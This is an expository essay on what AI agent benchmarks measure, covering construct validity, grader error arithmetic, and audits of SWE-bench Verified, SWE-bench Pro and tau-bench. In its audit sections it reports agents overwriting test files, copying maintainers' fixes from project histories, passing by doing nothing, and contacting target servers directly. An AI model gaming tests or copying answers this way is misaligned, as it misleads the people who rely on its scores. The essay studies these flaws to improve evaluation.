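# What AI agent benchmarks measure: task success, competence, agency and the ethics of scores

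## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps with tools, and a rule for scoring the result. The system is usually a large language model (a program that produces text) plus software that lets it act on something such as a code repository, a web browser or a company database. The score is normally the share of tasks the system completed. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. Governments have begun to use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of high-risk models have heavier obligations.

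In all of these uses, the score is taken as a sign of something else, such as skill at programming or readiness for a job. Whether it is a sign of such things depends first on how the score is produced.

### From instruction to score

Two widely used benchmarks show the parts of an agent benchmark. For the first, *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real software problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and report faults. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

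The second benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024; usually written tau-bench), tests customer service. An agent serves a customer, played by another language model, under a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A successor, tau2-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

The *instruction* in SWE-bench is the text of the issue, 195 words on average. In tau-bench, the agent sees the policy and whatever the customer types, while only the simulated customer gets the full instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Tau-bench worded each instruction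 so that only one outcome would satisfy both the customer and the policy, and drafts were rerun with a model to find ambiguities.

The *environment* is what the agent acts on. In SWE-bench it is a snapshot of a codebase, averaging about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. In the tau-bench shop it is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, together with the customer.

*Tools* are the actions open to the agent. The tau-bench shop has 15 functions, seven of which change the database. Some policy rules are built into the tools, so trying to charge an unknown payment method returns an error. The agent has to apply others unprompted, such as the airline's baggage allowances. SWE-bench prescribes no tools, only an input (an issue and a codebase) and an output (a patch, meaning a file of edits).

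Because of that gap, much depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and retries. The original SWE-bench experiments had no agent loop. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch from them. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. But at one common length limit, the search found none of the files edited in the real fix in almost half the cases. When the researchers supplied those files directly, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. Later systems such as SWE-agent, described in *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024), let the model work through an interface to the computer. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and harness together.

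A *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent saw, said and did during one attempt. Yao and colleagues describe an airline customer who wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids the change, so the agent must refuse and then propose cancelling and rebooking. Two attempts can have quite different trajectories and leave the same reservation in the database.

The *grader* turns the attempt into a pass or a fail. SWE-bench applies the patch and runs the project's tests: at least one that failed before the real fix, and a median of 51 others that check whether older functions still work. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) adds that the tests run in Docker, a sealed software container. The tau-bench grader multiplies two values, each 0 or 1:

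*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. For Mei Davis, the only permitted change is the return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card, and the agent's replies must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues concede that *r* = 1 may not be sufficient for success, since the agent could issue the return without asking her for the confirmation that the policy requires.

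The *score* is the combined result of the verdicts. For SWE-bench it is the percentage of issues resolved, and for tau-bench it is the average of *r*. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 61% on tau-bench's shop tasks and 35% on its airline tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced a revised selection, SWE-bench Verified, because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests. According to *J-tau* (2026), tau-bench still contains tasks that no agent can solve, or that have no single correct outcome, after revision.

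In a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, which covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, the model picks an option and the grader compares it with an answer key. The model may have guessed, but there is no doubt about which option it chose. An agent takes a long series of actions in an environment, and the grader inspects the results of those actions, so it can miss some of what the agent did.

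### The inferences people draw

Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a presentation in which a developer introduces a new system and labels SWE-bench as agentic coding, tau-bench as agentic tool use and GPQA as graduate-level reasoning. These labels already go beyond a count of verdicts, and readers infer still more. Their reasoning usually runs as follows.

1. The grader said pass, so the system did the task. This fails when a patch satisfies the tests and the fault persists for inputs that no test covers.
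2. The system did the task, so it has the capacity that the designers wanted to test. This fails when the system looked up the published fix. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, make it a condition of any capability claim that success should require the capability.
3. The system has the capacity, so it will be useful at work. Work also calls for consistency, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) relays a finding that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.
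4. The system is useful, so it is competent: an underlying capacity explains its performance and would show itself across suitable conditions.
5. The system is competent, so it is an agent, something that acts for goals of its own or for goals it has adopted. Accounts differ on what this requires, and the software industry's habit of calling any tool-using model an "agent" settles nothing.

Each of the five inferences needs its own evidence. Better tests for the SWE-bench issues would help assess the first but have no bearing on the fifth. The inferences also don't have to be established in order. A firm that has watched a system clear its support queue for six months has good grounds for calling it useful, whether or not the system turns out to be competent.

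### Construct validity and its kinds

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. An intelligence or personality test produces a number, and the tester wants to say that it measures something nobody can observe directly. The classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They use *construct* to mean a postulated attribute that the tester assumes test performance reflects. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct.

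Cronbach and Meehl explain the idea with an invented test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered, since X might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then needs to show that X correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with other anxiety scales, but not with social class or career aims. In a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, Cronbach and Meehl conclude that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

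*Content validity* is whether the tasks fairly sample the domain that the claim is about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark of "agentic tool use" that samples only the behaviour easiest to score automatically, such as whether calls to a program succeed. Such a benchmark would not test whether an agent can decide when not to use a tool or notice that a tool has returned nonsense. The same paper cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities and found none that covered self-replication or evading human oversight.

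A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a later outcome that someone cares about. For tau-bench, the outcome might be the share of real customers whose problems an agent resolves after a company installs it. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports doubts on this point, because simulated users may be more predictable than real people. Settling the question would require a study of deployed systems. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) ran 35 model configurations on office-style tasks and concluded that rankings on traditional benchmarks poorly predict practical agentic performance. But Roig measured practical performance with a benchmark built by his own company, so the result shows that the tests disagree, not that traditional benchmarks fail to predict outcomes at work.

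The other two kinds come from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). *Convergent validity* requires that different measures of the same construct agree. *Discriminant validity* requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else. The paper's classic case is a 1930s test of "social intelligence." Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and at least as strongly with a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait.

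*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) carries both requirements over to AI and names the latent factor model as the simplest way to express them. In its textbook form, a system's score on a benchmark is

score = λ × ability + error

where λ, the loading, says how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. With standardised scores and independent errors, two benchmarks of the same ability should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give an expected correlation of 0.72. A figure far below that suggests that at least one of the benchmarks depends largely on something else.

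Agent-safety benchmarks provide an example of both kinds. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three of them and found a median correlation between benchmarks of 0.22. A model near the top on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, could rank near the bottom on one measure from R-Judge, which has models judge whether records of agent behaviour are safe. That is poor convergence if all three benchmarks measure "safety". But the audit points out that they test different behaviours, in which case the problem is using one word for all of them. Small samples can also mislead. For example, one correlation was −0.64 with 7 models and +0.02 with 18.

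The audit found that discriminant validity depends heavily on the choice of metric. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on unsafe and safe records, correlated at 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly clears, correlated with MMLU at only 0.04 to 0.32. Two teams could therefore use the same records and report different safety scores, one that largely follows general knowledge and one that does not. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes discriminant validity as a requirement in its scoring rubric. A study of strategic deception, for example, should be able to distinguish it from sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user.

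Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. This happens in AI testing too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings of models with those from HELM, an established collection of results. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks (a mean rank correlation of 0.74) but only weakly on four others (0.25). The likely cause was answer formatting, since HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not.

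### A review of 445 benchmarks

Among the works discussed here, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, made the largest check of how often benchmark builders attend to any of this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". The search found 2,189 articles. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks represented it, how the tasks were scored and what the authors claimed from the scores.

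Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities. The review's example is AgentBench, an early agent benchmark, whose "agentic capabilities" include recognising what the user wants, alignment and producing structured output. A single score for several abilities does not show which one failed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew all their items from readily available datasets. Exact matching against a stored answer contributed to the score in 81.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences between models could be due to chance. About half the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

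The reviewers recommend, among other things, that authors define the phenomenon, control for unrelated skills, sample tasks deliberately, check for test items in training data and analyse models' errors. They apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school maths. Problems arise when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

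The review is limited as evidence about agent benchmarks because most of the benchmarks it covers were not agentic, and reasoning was the most common subject. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review still establishes that publication at a good conference does not guarantee construct validity. SWE-bench and tau-bench seem more realistic than average, but the meaning of their composite scores is no less open to question.

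### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think that no dataset can support some claims. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a benchmark of "general" language understanding or vision is similarly limited, because it contains a finite set of specific items that somebody chose for local reasons.

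Raji and colleagues examine two well-known benchmarks. GLUE's creators asked colleagues to suggest language tasks, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely by practical criteria such as licensing and format. No theory of language understanding determined the list. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, took 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Yet researchers and companies treated success on such benchmarks as progress towards general intelligence. Raji and colleagues argue that making the benchmarks larger would not solve the problem.

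Their paper deals with dataset benchmarks and predates current agents, but its point about selection also applies to agent benchmarks. Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because the data were easy to synthesise and the policies were easy to write from common sense. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have better tests. These reasons are sensible, but they don't come from an account of what tool use or software engineering consists of.

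Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a test which cannot support a grand claim may still support a modest one. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. They distinguish claims about a *criterion*, which is directly measurable, from claims about a *construct*, which is not. A claim needs more evidence the further its subject is from what the test measured.

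Under this scheme, different claims based on a tau-bench score require different evidence. The claim that a system will do well with more simulated customers of the same shop mainly requires showing that the existing tasks cover the range of such customers. A claim about real customers of a real shop concerns a different criterion, so it requires data linking the score to results there. A claim about "tool-use ability" as such concerns a construct and requires the full set of convergent and discriminant checks.

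Raji and colleagues accept the modest claims and recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, so only the broad claims remain in dispute. Salaudeen and colleagues think a broad claim needs a lot of evidence, which many evaluations together might provide. The history of measurement partly supports them. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the thermometer began as a stand-in for the sense of touch and became the better guide to temperature once its readings fitted together with melting points, gas pressures and finally a theory of heat. But those established relations were needed to justify the broad reading, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation has no explicit counterpart to them. Until it has one, Raji and colleagues are right in practice to dispute claims about "general" ability, even if they overstate the case in principle.

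Even the modest claims depend on the grader being right. An agent that returns Mei Davis's water bottle without asking her breaks the shop's policy, but it can still score 1.

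## When a pass verdict means that the task was done

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a grader's pass. A benchmark has *outcome validity* when the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has done the task. It has *task validity* when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the capacity the designers want to test. A pass is good evidence that the agent has that capacity only when both conditions hold.

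Outcome validity can fail through a *false pass*, where the grader accepts incorrect work. In one SWE-bench issue, seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to paired data. The project's test covers only pairs with both values missing. An IBM system's patch passed even though it stops with an error when only one value is missing. The opposite failure is a *false fail*, as when a grader rejects a correct answer because it lacks the word "Answer:" in front of it.

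Task validity can fail through a *shortcut*, which lets an agent do the task without the capacity the task is meant to test. For example, an agent might copy the maintainers' own fix from a project's history. The patch is correct and should pass, but the pass is no evidence that the agent could have found the fault itself. Task validity also fails when a task is *impossible* even for an agent that has the capacity. In WebArena, a benchmark of website use, limits on how often an agent could contact a test site stopped some agents from finishing.

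### The checklist and the audit

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same work. They drew the items from their experience building benchmarks, good practice elsewhere and faults other researchers had reported.

Ten items concern task validity, including whether the benchmark clears away leftovers between tasks, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach and freezes the environment after release. They also cover whether anyone has shown that the tasks can be solved, preferably with a program that solves them automatically. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, used a different check when they built a harder version of tau2-bench. They gave an agent the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details masked. If the agent could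 complete the task with these hints, the task was possible. This check cannot detect whether a task can be passed by a shortcut.

The checklist's 20 items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches for a phrase should handle the word "not" correctly and should not be fooled by an agent that lists every possible answer. If the grader runs software tests, someone should have checked them and measured how much of the code they exercise. A grader that compares final states should accept every valid state, detect unwanted changes elsewhere and use a target that an agent is unlikely to reach by accident. If a language model is the judge, there should be evidence that its verdicts agree with people's. The remaining 13 items cover reporting, including whether the developers give confidence intervals and results for a trivial agent.

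CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications, had two flaws of the kind the checklist can catch. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, which could appear there without having run. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. In another type of attack, agents succeeded so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug, and found that agents could contact the target server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

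For their audit, Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that leading developers cited between January 2024 and March 2025. They collected 17 widely used agentic benchmarks and assessed ten with open code. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table gives their estimates for the flaws they tested themselves.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
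|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
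| WebArena (website use) | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Some correct outcomes require no action, and some answers can be found by listing everything | An agent that outputs the whole database scores 40% |

WebArena's judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63.

The count of seven out of ten is a poor measure of how wrong the scores are, because a benchmark is counted if it misses even one item. MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, counts as having a task flaw only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer counts equally, though its flaw could make every score meaningless. The measured effects in the table are more informative. The audit found that one benchmark, Cybench, met every item on both kinds of validity. Its cybersecurity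 challenges require an answer in a specified format that is too complex to guess, and the agent cannot access where the answer is stored. Developers may have since repaired some of the other benchmarks. Keren and colleagues note, for example, that a later version of tau-bench corrected dozens of invalid tasks.

### The agent that does nothing

Some tau-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks require no change to the database and no particular information in the reply. An agent that returns an empty response passes all of them. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because the empty response gets the same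 score every time.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful. If all its passes came from the other 62% of tasks, which call for a change or an answer, it completed 56% of those, but if all its passes came from refusals, it completed none of them. The published score is compatible with either extreme, and a company choosing an agent would want to know which is closer to the truth.

Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about which condition fails here. In their main text, they call it a failure of task validity, since the empty agent passes without understanding any ticket rules. But in their detailed assessment, they give tau-bench full marks on all ten task items and take points off on outcome items about answers and states that are too easy to hit. So they don't count tau-bench, their main example of a task-validity failure, among the seven benchmarks that have one.

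The disagreement comes from two readings of the task. If the task is to leave a non-refundable booking unchanged, the empty agent has done it, so the pass is correct and the fault is that the task requires no skill. On the other reading, the task is to serve the customer, which means checking the booking and explaining that the policy rules out the change. The empty agent has done neither, so the pass is false. This second reading is better because tau-bench is supposed to test customer service, and its designers meant the agent to recognise and reject such requests. The problem is therefore with outcome validity, and the grader should be fixed.

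The final database is the same whether an agent refuses a request or does nothing, so a grader that checks only the database cannot distinguish the two. The trajectory differs, because an agent that refuses properly looks up the reservation and writes to the customer. Keren and colleagues report that tau-bench supports checks on actions and on communication, but that the main score leaves them out in most tasks. Including these checks would catch an agent that does nothing, but not one that looks up every booking and then refuses every request. To catch that agent too, the designers could pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and count a success only when the agent handles both correctly.

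Developers can run an agent that does nothing and publish its score, a simpler precaution that would have revealed the problem before release. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included results for anything Zhu and colleagues would count as a trivial agent.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

The effect of grading errors on a score depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really does, *s* the share of its correct work that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong work that the grader accepts. Then

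score = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent does 50 out of 100 tasks correctly, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2. The grader accepts 45 of the 50 correct attempts and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so the score is 55%. The score is only five points too high, although the grader made 15 mistakes, because the 5 correct attempts it rejected offset 5 of the 10 wrong ones it accepted.

The formula can also be written as

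score = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

If *s* and *f* are the same for every agent, and *s* is larger than *f*, an agent that does more tasks always has a higher expected score. Expected scores then rank agents correctly, even though the scores are wrong. In the example, an agent that does none of the tasks scores 20%, a perfect agent scores 90%, and a true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 7.

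When *s* or *f* differs between agents, the ranking can reverse. A second agent might do 60% of the tasks but tend to name its functions differently from the project's maintainers, so that only 70% of its correct work passes the tests. With *f* still at 0.2, it scores 0.42 + 0.08, or 50%, while the first agent scores 55% despite doing fewer tasks. The empty tau-bench agent is a real case of unequal *f*. If silence never counts as serving the customer, its *p* is 0 and all 38% of its score is false passes.

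Errors of this sort can change real rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study, UTBoost, which added tests to two selections from SWE-bench. Wrong patches had passed on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 8% in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set. Scores were too high by only about 2%, but the extra tests changed 24% of the leaderboard positions for Verified and 41% for Lite. Agents near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so small errors can reorder them.

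Someone who knows *s* and *f* can recover the true rate, since *p* = (score − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). An overall error rate alone is much less useful. Zhu and colleagues give an example based on BIRD, in which agents translate questions into database queries and 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. They assume that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of fails are mistaken. On that assumption, the leading system's 74.9% becomes about 69%, and its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. But one could equally assume that the grader misjudges 11.65% of correct answers and 11.65% of incorrect ones, in which case the formula gives a true rate of about 82%. Finding out whether the published score is too high or too low would therefore require regrading a sample of both passes and fails.

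### OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove bad tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the organisers kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

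The auditors selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The auditors judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required specific implementation details. One task is to make Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The task description includes only one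 of the faults, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% figure covers only the audited problems, all of which a model often failed. Models often fail problems whose tests reject correct work, so the audited group probably had a higher share of flawed problems than the benchmark as a whole. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 in this exercise. Few of those can be impossible, because o3 solved them consistently, but they could still contain false passes, which a search among failures was unlikely to find.

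Even the minimum of 82 flawed problems matters for the highest scores. If an agent could not pass any of them fairly, its highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. Further gains would then be hard to interpret, and the audit found a reason to distrust them.

SWE-bench uses public code, which AI developers also use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not call for. In its written reasoning, the model wrote that such a parameter may have been added around version 4.1 of the web framework Django, which is correct. To check more widely whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix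 or specific wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

Exposure of this kind is a shortcut, but it also affects how the grader performs. A model that has seen the maintainers' code is more likely to use the names that a strict test requires, so its *s* is higher than that of an equally skilled model that has not seen the code. Exposure and strict tests together can produce the reversal described above.

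OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development, and stopped reporting the score. The evidence is a reason to distrust small gains near the ceiling, but it doesn't show that all recent gains came from exposure to the problems. The questioning showed that models remembered some problems, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix while it asked its questions, so it could have given too much away. OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the worst cases, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

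OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as more realistic and more resistant to contamination. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time the auditors started from the whole public set of 731 tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the figure for SWE-bench Verified,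 it describes the full set, although it would miss any broken task that the filter failed to flag.

The second audit also found errors in both directions. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions, it found tests that check too little and so let unfinished work pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

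Models can therefore pass some of the tasks that this audit calls "broken." A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. The AI agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only about 30 tasks on the first count and 69 on the second, so models must also have passed some tasks with other faults. They may have guessed the missing requirements or learned them in training, or the reviewers may have been too strict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

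OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so outside replication would be valuable. But the individual examples are easy to check because the issues and tests are public.

### What fixes the meaning of "done"

All these audits require a standard of success other than the grader's verdict, because without one a grader could not be wrong. Hardly anyone who uses a score defines success as whatever passes. Under that definition, every benchmark would have perfect outcome validity, and the seaborn patch would count as a repair even though the software still fails on ordinary data.

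The instruction, the natural alternative, is often incomplete. A BIRD question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. One correct query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns just one of them. The question doesn't favour either, so accepting only the first adds a requirement that isn't in the question. In other cases, the context supplies the missing details. Before calling a vaguely described SWE-bench Pro task broken, OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a developer could work out those details from nearby code and the project's conventions.

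A workable standard, then, is that an agent has done a task when the result meets the request as a competent person in that setting would understand it. This standard does not depend on the grader, and it explains the verdicts in the clear cases. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from the Pyreverse issue, and any airline clerk knows that a customer needs a reply. Some cases remain borderline, which may partly explain why the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro arrived at 200 and 249. Designers can reduce the number of borderline cases by stating requirements outright. If the Pyreverse issue had specified the function's name, a test for that name would have been fair. Whether maintainers would want to merge the resulting patch is a separate question.

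If the standard lies outside the grader, somebody has to compare the two. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that for many leading benchmarks this has never happened. It proposes an upper limit on the validity of a whole evaluation:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the construct, *V*₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the grader's verdicts agree with an independent reference. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give a limit of 0.42. The paper presents the formula as a heuristic, not a proven result.

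The paper leaves *V*₃ blank for tau-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench. It measures *V*₃ by agreement between raters, but these benchmarks use a deterministic grader instead, a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same result. Such a rule can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a grader that searches for "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." The paper infers that the validity of these graders has not been assessed in any form that its model can use.

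The point about consistency is correct and important, since a fixed rule can look more trustworthy than a human judge simply because it never varies. The claim that nobody has assessed the graders goes too far. Anyone who reads an attempt and judges it independently is a second rater. The paper itself cites a study of another benchmark in which agreement between a phrase-matching grader and human annotators was close to chance (a kappa of 0.049), while two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. UTBoost and OpenAI's engineers have also examined whether SWE-bench's tests accept the right patches. *Measurement Without Validity* enters the SWE-bench and OSWorld findings under *V*₁, while acknowledging that Zhu and colleagues classify them as problems of outcome validity. Some of the evidence that seems to be missing from *V*₃ is therefore listed under *V*₁.

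The numbers in that column are also unreliable. The paper sets *V*₁ at 0.62 for tau-bench's shop tasks by subtracting the do-nothing agent's 38% from 1, but the agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. Its 6% on the shop tasks would give 0.94. For SWE-bench, the paper uses 0.59, derived from the 41% of leaderboard positions that changed, but that share doesn't measure how many tasks are valid. Zhu and colleagues assign the 41% to SWE-bench Verified in an appendix, but their main text and the blog post indicate that it belongs to SWE-bench Lite.

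A narrower version of the argument still holds. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro count flawed tasks, but a flawed task can still produce a correct verdict. None of the audits gives *s* and *f* for each agent on the leaderboard, and a reader would need those figures to correct the scores or to trust a close ranking. To get them, engineers would have to regrade a random sample of each agent's passes and fails without knowing which agent wrote the patch or whether it had passed the tests.

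## Scores earned by shortcuts

Regrading patches blind would correct many grading errors, but someone has to read the trajectory to catch an agent that copied the maintainers' own fix.

Shortcuts are seldom a problem in a written exam, because the answer key is in another room and nothing the candidate writes can change the marking scheme. An agent, however, can often run programs, read files and search the internet, and the grader may run in the same container where the agent worked. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that running code gives an agent many unintended ways to solve a task. Designers can't simply remove these abilities, because the benchmark is supposed to test how well the agent uses them.

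### Exposed, used and credited

Shao and colleagues call the property at stake *protocol validity*: a score supports a capability claim only while the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, which Shao and colleagues write as

*P* = {*E*, *I*, *S*, *V*}

where *E* is the environment, *I* the information that reaches the agent, *S* the scoring rule and *V* the verification, meaning the evidence that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. A shortcut and a false pass can both break protocol validity, because either can earn an agent the score without the capacity.

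Shao and colleagues look for three links to show that a shortcut has spoiled a score: the protocol exposed something that bears on the score, the agent used it, and the grader credited the result. For example, one task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, is to write a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design has 60 comparisons and is publicly documented. An agent wrote it out and received full marks, though its trajectory showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself. All three links are present, although the agent broke no rule.

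A score may be sound even if the agent had access to a shortcut. An agent that opens a hidden file but never uses it has not inflated its score, and neither has one that copies exposed answers but gets no credit for them. Shao and colleagues make one exception, for graders that give unearned credit without the agent exploiting them. If an empty submission gets full marks, the score is misleading even though the agent used no shortcut.

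When researchers can score the same task with and without the shortcut, the difference measures the inflation:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

In one probe, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so *G* was 0.621.

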